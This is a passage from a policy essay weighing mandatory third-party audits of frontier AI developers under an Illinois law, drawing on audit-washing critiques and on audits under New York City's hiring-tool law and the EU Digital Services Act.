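These limits weaken the wider argument, because one of the main reasons to audit a company is its incentive to mislead people, and an auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively doing so. The audits that are feasible soon would be better at catching carelessness and wishful thinking than fraud. That could still be very valuable, since a company can cause a disaster without lying to anyone, but the benefit is more modest than the phrase "grading their own homework" suggests.

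The Illinois Act doesn't specify an assurance level, so until the field agrees on auditing standards, two audits that comply with the Act could deserve very different amounts of trust.

### An example: are the model's weights safe from theft?

Suppose a developer claims that organized criminals could not steal its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The two hypothetical audits below use the methods and have the limits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

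An AAL-1 auditor has four weeks and receives access to the model's ordinary interface, a signed statement from management, an organization chart, a summary of the company's security measures and interviews with a few key staff. Testing the model through the interface reveals almost nothing about the risk that its weights will be stolen, because they are stored elsewhere. The auditor can check that a security policy exists, that somebody is responsible for it and that the interviews are consistent with it. Existing certificates help a little, such as the one Anthropic holds for ISO 27001, a general standard for information security.

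The auditor could honestly conclude that it found nothing in the documents or interviews that contradicts the company's claim, and that it did not test whether the protections work. If a researcher had left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, this auditor would probably not find it.

An AAL-2 auditor has several months, reads the detailed security documents and records of past incidents, and talks to the engineers who run the systems. The auditor can also bring in penetration testers, specialists who try to break into the systems.

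Auditors would do part of their work by sampling. Say a company has granted 2,000 permissions to use systems that hold the weights, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds that all were properly approved. If 5% of all the permissions were improper, a sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true share is below 5%. But that could still leave nearly 100 improper permissions, and a thief could use any one of them to steal the weights.

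This auditor could conclude: "On the systems we sampled, the company controlled access as it said it did, and our testers did not reach the weights by the routes they tried." That is far stronger than the AAL-1 conclusion, but it doesn't establish that criminals could not steal the weights, because the auditor still has to assume that the company disclosed every system that holds a copy. Brundage and colleagues note that someone could get around many controls simply by carrying the weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

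The AAL-2 auditor could much more easily show that the claim is false, because one successful break-in by the testers would disprove it.

An audit's result also depends on the standard the auditor checks against. If the company's framework promised only two-step login and a record of who opened which files, a compliance auditor could confirm that both were in place and pass the company, even if a skilled thief could defeat both measures.

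### A narrower proposal: compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues would accept that limitation in return for something simpler. They propose what is essentially a voluntary compliance audit, though they call it a "third-party compliance review", partly because "compliance audit" usually implies a legal obligation. By May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. Homewood and colleagues name two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, that had committed to commissioning such reviews.

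The reviewer's main difficulty is turning a general promise into something checkable. Take a promise to keep a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe, accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break this into five yes-or-no questions:

- Do two named people monitor the safety case?
- Do on-call engineers have a procedure for escalating incidents?
- Do product managers have a system for sorting feedback from users?
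- Does the company review possible threats every quarter?
- Does the team meet to discuss the safety case after each release?

The reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls. The method is common in finance, but the company, or a firm it hires, would normally write the controls, so a company that wanted an easy review could write controls that are easy to meet.

Homewood and colleagues describe audits that vary widely in rigor. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm looks at high-level sources such as public statements, board minutes and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and AI specialists work together every year, using interviews, internal records and technical tests. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas.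 The Illinois Act also requires annual audits, and it requires fuller publication than the comprehensive version, but it doesn't make a company delay anything.

Supporters of mandatory audits expect them to improve developers' behavior as well as reveal it. Studies of other workplaces have found that people tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they have hidden from their managers. Audits could also reduce the pressure on developers to rush. Some developers decide how much risk to accept partly by looking at what rivals have released, and evidence that a rival is keeping its promises may reassure them.

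Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a release, and a reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient. Some company promises are also too vague to break. Anthropic's framework, for example, said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Homewood and colleagues want companies to state the conditions under which they must consult someone.

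### From useful audits to a legal duty

The strongest argument for requiring audits is that voluntary ones are likely to miss the companies that most need them. Audits take money and time, so a careful developer that pays for them is at a disadvantage to a careless one that makes the same claims without an audit. Customers may reward the careful company, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that customer pressure will influence every developer. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, has not prioritized selling to outside users.

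Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may also hold back. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard some evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A legal duty would guarantee that some audit takes place, but evaluators would still face this pressure if the company could choose a different auditor the next year.

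Despite this reasoning, Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular mandate. To speed up adoption, they ask governments to settle whether insurance policies cover AI risks and to require audits in government procurement, especially for health and defense. They write that a general mandate would help if market pressure proved too weak, but that it might not improve safety enough to justify the burden on developers. Their argument that nearly every frontier developer should take part seems to me to support a mandate more than their recommendations do.

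Others openly support mandatory audits. Soder, also one of the 48 authors, and Oueslati argued that the EU's code of practice should require outside assessment by default and exempt a company only if it could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. The final code has a similar exemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal standard to include a verification requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the Illinois mandate and urges other states to go further by setting standards for the frameworks themselves.

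Several prominent endorsements of auditing do not call for making it mandatory. The California report called independent verification necessary but did not endorse specific legislation, as a California State Senate press release acknowledged. Legislators turned its advice on third-party assessment into a requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, but later removed the requirement. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards on evaluators' independence and access, which a company could meet voluntarily. That month Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

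Voluntary public promises could have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break the pledges they made at the White House, including the pledge to work with an outside auditor. But the commission could hold a company only to what it had promised, and the accord lets the company decide the scope of the audit.

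Opponents of the Illinois law objected mainly to its timing. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, testified that frontier AI had no recognized audit standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. The NYU center replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare, that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task, and that the mandate will itself create demand for auditors and methods. The last point is plausible, since few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy, but it is still a prediction. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages corner-cutting. They want the supply of competent auditors measured so that lawmakers can base mandates on realistic estimates.

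Singer and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A compliance audit is a fairly cautious response because it commits the government to checking companies' promises without deciding what every company must promise. It can also produce evidence for later laws if the auditors look hard enough.

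People disagree about whether a legal duty would make developers examine their models more closely. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks organizations that undergo an assessment only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum, and that assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.

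## The objection that audits give false assurance

A weak audit can leave the public worse off than no audit, because people may trust a company more once it has passed. Researchers who study algorithms in hiring, policing and welfare use the term "audit-washing" for using a weak or narrow audit to make a system or company look safer or more accountable than it is. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu used the term in the title of their 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. O'Shaughnessy's concern that companies will do the minimum is a recent version of the same objection.

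A hypothetical example shows how an audit can give false assurance. Suppose half of all developers have poor safeguards, and a weak audit passes 90% of them and 95% of the rest. A pass then lowers the chance that a developer has poor safeguards only from 50% to about 49%. A thorough audit that passed 20% of the developers with poor safeguards and 95% of the rest would lower it to about 17%. Both auditors can truthfully report a pass. The weak audit does harm when customers or lawmakers treat its pass like the thorough one, for instance by dropping their own checks. It does much less harm if everyone knows it is weak.

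### How a weak audit passes for a strong one

Two early examples come from companies that sell software for screening job candidates. HireVue hired an auditing firm, ORCAA, and critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a nondisclosure agreement. The second company, pymetrics, funded a study by outside academics, who examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. It marketed the study as a third-party audit, although several of its employees were co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) cites both cases as reasons to standardize audit methods and disclosure. The auditors may have done sound work in both cases, since the critics objected largely to how the companies presented it.

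A company can also use a favorable result to draw attention away from what nobody checked. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed its software was 100% accurate for every demographic group under a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the claim did not address the legal and ethical problems with how Clearview had collected its face images.

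Raji and her co-authors also studied how other fields organize audits, from nursing homes to children's toys, and grouped the differences into five design choices. For each choice, the table shows one way a weak audit could be accepted and what Illinois decided.

| Design choice | How a weak audit can get through | The Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | The company steers the auditor toward harmless subjects | Fixes the subjects; the company sets its own thresholds and safeguards |
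| Independence | The auditor softens findings to keep a client | The company chooses and pays the auditor; the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Auditor's privileges | The auditor sees only what the company selects | Grants "all materials reasonably necessary"; no explicit right to interview staff or test models |
| Professional standards | A cursory check counts as an audit | Requires "generally accepted" standards, which the field has not yet settled |
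| Action after the audit | The company hides or ignores the findings | Requires a summary and a redacted report; does not stop a release |

When a law leaves one of these choices open, someone with a stake in the result may make it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites an example from Goodman and Tréhu. The EU's Digital Services Act did not specify how to audit a platform, so the accounting firm Deloitte proposed using its own methods.

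### Outsiders whom the company did not hire

Raji and colleagues distinguish external oversight, by people with no job or contract at the company, from internal oversight, which includes the work of hired consultants. An Illinois auditor, whom the developer picks and pays, would count as internal. So would the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, who work under agreements with those companies. The Illinois Act treats its auditor as a third party, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues call any contractor a "second party" and reserve "third party" for people with no obligations to the company.

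The case for such outsiders rests on what they have found. ProPublica, a news organization, showed that a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Gender Shades, an academic audit of commercial facial analysis, embarrassed companies and also the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The agency had therefore overlooked that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues credit work by outsiders with lawsuits, moratoriums and the redesign or recall of several systems.

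Only part of this record applies to frontier AI. ProPublica and Gender Shades studied systems whose outputs outsiders could obtain. Outsiders can also test a public chatbot and may well find biased or dangerous answers. But to examine internal models and records, they need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access. Relying on cooperation gives the company the influence that these critics distrust, which is why Raji and colleagues count access to data and systems among the features an effective audit regime needs.

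### What auditors reported in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also asked auditors about their work. They identified 438 people at 189 organizations who audited algorithms or did closely related work, interviewed ten leading figures, and then sent a survey to contacts at every organization. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit. The rest included researchers, advocates and a few regulators.

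Almost all respondents wanted the law to require audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all AI systems. But the audits they described could not yet guarantee much. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardized framework and set of tools. While 82% of respondents wanted the law to require at least some disclosure of results, only seven of the 43 auditors whom the researchers asked for a link to their audit process supplied any documentation, and four supplied results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing these. About two-thirds of the auditors had no commitment from the company to fix the problems they found within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make.

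The 80% figure is easy to overread, because an auditor would count toward it after a single rejected recommendation, even a minor or mistaken one. The sample of auditors was small, most respondents worked in the United States or Europe, and many of the questions concerned bias, so the percentages provide little direct evidence about frontier developers. Auditors also stand to gain business from a mandate, though the survey found overwhelming support for one among non-auditors too. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a competent audit can still change nothing, because auditors have no power over what developers do with the findings. Illinois auditors will have the same problem, although publication will make their findings harder to hide.

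The survey's respondents split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company called Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses". Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. Either mistake could produce audit-washing. Illinois chose the looser approach, leaving methods to professional standards. Three years after the survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

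### The argument that audits entrench company power

In "Moving beyond audits", a chapter of the AI Now report *2023 Landscape*, Kak and Myers West (2023) argue that governments should stop treating audits as the main way to control technology companies.

Part of the AI Now Institute's argument is that a general-purpose system can do so many kinds of harm in so many places that it is hard to say in advance what an auditor should look for. O'Neil, although she sold audits for a living, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse and systemic for any simple template. A frontier model has at least as many uses as a social network. AI Now expects audits to decline into a "checkbox" exercise if there is no agreed definition of harm.

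The other part is political. Audits require a company to inspect and document its work, and a large company can treat that as a routine expense. AI Now believes that this takes attention away from rules that would make companies change what they do. It cites two critics of the research field, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask whether a system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. Similarly, an auditor might confirm that a frontier developer followed every safety procedure while building something that many people think nobody should build yet.

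The evidence for this displacement is mixed. AI Now notes that Microsoft, Google, Meta and others created their own auditing tools, and that a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and voluntary frameworks were preferable. This shows that business groups prefer voluntary measures to rules, but not that they welcome compulsory audits. NetChoice, for example, fought the audit requirement in Illinois.

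The FRONTIER Act fits AI Now's thesis better, because the original bill paired federal audits with limits on state AI laws. A developer could reasonably accept the audit in exchange for avoiding stricter state laws.

Companies also continue to shape the terms of outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a two-stage risk assessment, with one stage for a model's capabilities and one for its safeguards. Internal teams carry out both, and outsiders take part "where appropriate". *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital will largely drive the field, and that the firms and standards bodies will turn the law's general duties into their own routines. Anthropic's decision to use Accenture, a large consulting firm,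 for embedded evaluation is consistent with that prediction.

Two of AI Now's complaints apply less well to the Illinois audits. AI Now worries that audits put the work on researchers and affected communities, who have few resources, but in Illinois the developer must pay. Much of its criticism is also about technical tests for bias, and it sees more promise in "governance audits", which examine how a company makes decisions and oversees its own work. An Illinois auditor must assess internal controls and the authority of senior staff, which is close to a governance audit. But AI Now hoped the public would see this information, and in Illinois the company may redact it first.

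### When the company writes the standard

The audit-washing argument is strongest against compliance audits, because a developer can pass by promising little. Nearly all the audit programs that Raji and colleagues surveyed have specific standards that limit what the auditor must judge. Organic food inspectors apply a federal standard that farmers cannot change, but a frontier developer in Illinois writes most of the standard it is audited against.

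Suppose one developer promises to have outside biologists test every new model before anyone uses it, and a second promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. Over the year, the first has nine of its ten models tested and skips the tenth to meet a deadline. The second considers testing each of its ten models and decides against it every time. An honest compliance auditor has to report a deviation at the first company and none at the second, although the first has done far more to find out whether its models are dangerous. Anyone who compares only the headline results will therefore trust the second company more.

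A developer that gets a bad report for not testing every model, as its framework promised, can avoid another by doing the tests or by promising less, and promising less takes less work. Illinois law strengthens the incentive to promise less by letting the attorney general sue a company for breaking its own framework. A mandate could therefore make frameworks vaguer over time, even if every auditor is competent and honest.

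Other pressures work against this. The Act requires each framework to cover ten subjects, so a company cannot leave out the difficult ones. Frameworks are public, and groups such as SaferAI grade them, so a company that obviously weakened its framework would attract criticism. Employees and large customers may also object. Nobody knows yet which pressures will prevail, but researchers could find out with fairly little effort by counting the specific, checkable promises in each company's framework now and again after two or three rounds of audits.

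Lawmakers and auditors could also remove much of the incentive by adding an outside standard, as the FRONTIER Act would with its federal minimums and adequacy assessments. Brundage and colleagues would also measure a company against the industry's best practice, so the second developer in the example would get a bad report for testing nothing. The objection to self-written standards is serious for the current Illinois audit, but it doesn't apply to audits that use an outside standard.

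### Risks and harms that the audit leaves out

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. The center's example is a New York City law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

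Frontier audits could easily neglect the harms that affect people most. The researchers who developed the idea of audit-washing were concerned with algorithms that had wrongly denied people welfare benefits, mortgages and kidney transplants, or had contributed to wrongful arrests. None of these would count as a catastrophic risk under the Illinois Act. If thousands of employers used one frontier model to sort job applications and it treated some applicants unfairly, the auditor could ignore the problem and still comply with the Act.

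Lawmakers can reasonably defend the narrow scope. Discrimination laws already cover some of these harms, and a team that knows how to test for help with biological weapons may know little about hiring. The critics also want clear targets. At a workshop in October 2024, Raji called for audits that cover the whole social and technical system around an algorithm while keeping clear objectives, according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog. Objectives are harder to keep clear as an audit gets broader. Separate audits for separate harms would ease this conflict but cost more. A narrow audit misleads people mainly when a company advertises it as a broad one, so an Illinois developer that passes should not be able to tell customers that auditors have found its model safe.

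Auditors may also overlook sources of risk if they study only the technology. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the center's guidelines recommend that audits also examine incentives inside AI companies. For example, an auditor could ask whether managers' bonuses depend on release dates, or whether anyone has ever delayed a release over a safety concern. The answers might predict future failures better than another round of tests on the current model. The guidelines also call for a wide range of expertise, including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. The Illinois Act specifies only experience with experts in frontier model safety.

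An audit is most likely to protect companies more than people when passing it brings a legal benefit. California's SB 813, for example, originally offered developers of certified models a defense against injury claims. If a certifier had missed a danger, that defense could have left an injured person worse off than if there had been no audit. The Illinois Act attaches no such defense to a favorable audit, so false assurance does less harm there.

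### Whether a legal duty invites minimum effort

O'Shaughnessy and Bauer-Kahan may disagree less than they seem to about legal duties. If companies do only the minimum, as he expects, the value of a mandatory audit depends on how much the law requires, and she is asking for it to require a lot. The Illinois Act requires a fair amount of disclosure, but an auditor might satisfy it without testing any models. Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Such standards would address this gap.

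Stricter requirements do less to address O'Shaughnessy's other concern, that assessors need people inside the company to want the assessment to succeed. Employees may volunteer fewer problems to an auditor when the company's lawyers are preparing for a possible lawsuit. Several people interviewed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues described companies that preferred not to know about problems. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of AI Now, said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". A company cannot refuse a mandatory audit, but an Illinois audit report can become evidence against it, so it still has a reason to tell the auditor no more than it must.

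Voluntary audits don't necessarily bring more goodwill. In the same survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. A company that invites an auditor may sincerely want to find its mistakes, but companies that don't want to know about theirs won't invite one. O'Shaughnessy's point is a good reason to keep voluntary audits alongside the mandate, so that a careful company can let an assessor explore problems without waiting for the annual report.

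Publication could also discourage auditors from doing minimal work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality. There is some support for this in the 2022 survey, in which Costanza-Chock and her co-authors asked respondents to name the best auditors. Everyone named by more than one person had published at least one audit. This could mean that publishing leads to good work, or only that people can't admire work they haven't seen. In frontier AI, evaluators will often have less of each other's work to judge, since a developer may redact the evidence that mattered most, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in November.

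### Stricter audits or different rules

Most of these critics want stricter audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend a legal mandate, with clearly defined standards, disclosure of key findings and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. Raji and colleagues want more kinds of outsiders to take part, though they conclude that audits alone probably won't hold companies accountable. The Center for Democracy and Technology objects to carelessly designed audits, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* accepts that auditing will continue and focuses on what form it should take. Someone could hold any of these views and still support the Illinois Act as a first step.

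In 2023 the AI Now Institute instead wanted governments to put more of their effort into rules that restrict what companies may do, though it saw some value in greater visibility. It compared broad audits unfavorably with investigations by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago. In those cases officials began with a clearly stated violation and examined the algorithm alongside other evidence, including testimony from executives. Raji took a position between the two camps in 2024, calling for both better audits and outright bans on some uses of AI.

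The rules AI Now prefers would still need someone to check compliance. If a law forbade developers to train a model above a certain size without specified protections against theft, an inspector would have to examine many of the same servers and records as an auditor, and interview many of the same employees. But the law would define what counts as failure, rather than the company. Illinois has started by requiring audits and has left companies to write most of that definition. If the state completes several rounds of audits and no legislature has set standards for the frameworks themselves by then, AI Now's warning that audits displace stronger rules will look much more convincing.

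## What mandated audits have done so far

No frontier developer has undergone an audit under the Illinois Act, so the evidence comes from two laws that require outside audits in related fields and from a new study of how AI companies have responded to outside evaluations. A New York City law requires employers to hire auditors to test their hiring software, but most employers could decide that the law did not apply to them, and the city barely checked. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo audits. Auditors there reported many failures, but it is much less clear what their reports led to.

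### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers New York City employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion. Every year an independent auditor must test each tool for racial and sex bias. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for the same job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using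 a tool with a very low ratio as long as it publishes the result.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an attempt to measure how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

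The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because there were seven possible explanations for a missing document:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has paid for an audit but decided not to publish it.
- It sends the notice to candidates privately.
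- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these are violations. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, which the researchers called "null compliance."

Employers had a lot of discretion to decide that the law didn't cover them. A tool counts only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, some of whom said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

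Illinois avoids most of this problem because its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, not on how a company describes its own decisions. Only a few well-known companies could meet both thresholds, so a missing report would be easy to notice. The low numbers in New York are a good argument against letting companies decide whether a law covers them, but they provide little evidence about whether an audit is useful once it happens.

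### What the New York audits contained

Gerchick and her co-authors collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. So auditors hired by employers did report bad results, and some employers published them.

Other employers probably kept their audits private. In the smaller set of audits that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors had told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help a rejected candidate or a federal regulator bring a case that could cost far more than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine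 at $547,500 a year.

A frontier developer in Illinois will face a similar choice, since the attorney general could use its audit report against it. Hiding the whole report would be harder, so the developer might rely on redactions instead.

The published ratios are also less reliable than they look. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor had to leave them out of the calculation. Suppose 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of the white applicants advance, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black and none advanced, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation wherever an audit disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption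 is extreme, and when they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty, given that the audits exist only to report these ratios.

A few audits barely tested the tool. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about a client that had no data on gender and assumed its applicants were half men and half women. Another said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results".

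The methods used in these audits were weak, partly because the city allowed them to be, and better enforcement of the duty to publish would not have fixed them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules specify what an audit must report but let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In the New York record, the best support for the audit-washing argument is one vendor's announcement that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Illinois may be more exposed to this problem than New York. Both leave methods to auditors, but auditors in Illinois will have to judge things that are much harder to measure than an impact ratio.

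Illinois gives auditors better access to evidence than Local Law 144 does. Local Law 144 places duties only on employers, but the vendors that built the software often held the data. Auditors described long arguments with vendors, who cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws consider placing audit duties on vendors too. In Illinois, the audited company built the model itself, so the auditor doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier that has no duty to cooperate.

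The law also had some benefits. One auditor said the work led clients to document their AI systems in one place and gave staff a common language for discussing them. One surveyed employer had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs to comply. Another interviewee saw the law as a necessary first attempt that was bound to be bad.

None of this shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and employers often replace last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and her co-authors found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Illinois, by contrast, requires each developer to send its redacted report to state officials.

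### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but the city's hotline operators misdirected 75% of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff.

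The 17 potential problems were not proven violations, and the comptroller was reviewing the department, not the hiring tools. But the gap is large enough to show that the city was missing potential problems that a more careful reader could find in public documents. Relying on complaints made this worse, because a job seeker who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one. In mid-2025, two years after the law took effect, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it.

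The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement as a result, though they write for a consulting firm that sells these audits. If they are right, the next few years will show how much of the failure was due to enforcement. More employers would probably publish audits, but the data in those audits would stay weak unless the city also changed its rules.

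Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditing needs public oversight, and the comptroller's review supports this view. Illinois officials will have far fewer reports to read than New York City's, but each will be longer, more technical and partly redacted. An agency that struggled to check tables of selection rates would have little chance of spotting a weak argument about whether a model can evade human control.

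### Europe's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act is a closer guide to what may happen in Illinois because it covers a small number of very large companies, its auditors check many duties, and the company hires the auditor. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance with the Act.

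*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that the Act requires the auditor to reach its conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance". The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Platforms also publish implementation reports, such as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), on their response to the audit.

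Large professional-services firms did most of the auditing. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). Deloitte and FTI Consulting also took part. The firms' experience was mainly in financial and sustainability reporting. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* warns that this experience does not necessarily prepare a firm to judge how a platform handles issues such as paid posts by influencers.

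Still, firms were available to do the audits when the law required them, and 19 platforms and search engines had audits to publish at the end of 2024. This is some evidence for the NYU Stern center's claim that a mandate creates a supply of auditors. It is weaker evidence that the auditors will be competent. A large accounting firm may find it easier to learn content moderation than biosecurity.

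Every audit report in the 2024 round except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the round published in November and December 2025, Compact counted 19 negative opinions. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornographic site, received a fully positive one.

These totals are weaker evidence of poor compliance than they seem. Suppose an auditor checks 80 duties and a platform has an independent 98% chance of meeting each one. The platform will still fail at least one duty about 80% of the time (1 − 0.98^80 ≈ 0.80). A count of reports with negative conclusions doesn't show whether a platform failed one duty or half of them.

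In the 2025 round, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. The worst result was on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported and how they could challenge the decision. On that duty, 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in the system's reputation, but it had little reason to exaggerate the failures of companies that might hire it.

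An auditor can check that duty by sampling notices. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has done enough about risks to elections or public health, which the Act also requires. Similarly, an auditor of a frontier AI developer could confidently report that the developer published a document late, but say much less about whether its safeguards against biological misuse are adequate.

Many of the Act's duties are broad, so somebody has to decide what counts as meeting them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that the audits disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined. For example, if the law requires a prompt answer and the platform defines "prompt" as 30 days, an auditor who accepts that benchmark will pass a platform that takes 29. The Observatory considers the disclosure useful because outsiders can then object to the benchmarks.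 In *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), Zornetta studied the 19 reports from the first round and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. Verification was supposed to be the audits' main advantage over the platforms' own reports, which researchers already distrusted.

Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* was more positive, calling the assessments and audits the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these platforms to date. Both judgments can be right, because the earlier public record was so limited that an audit could add a great deal and still leave important claims unchecked.

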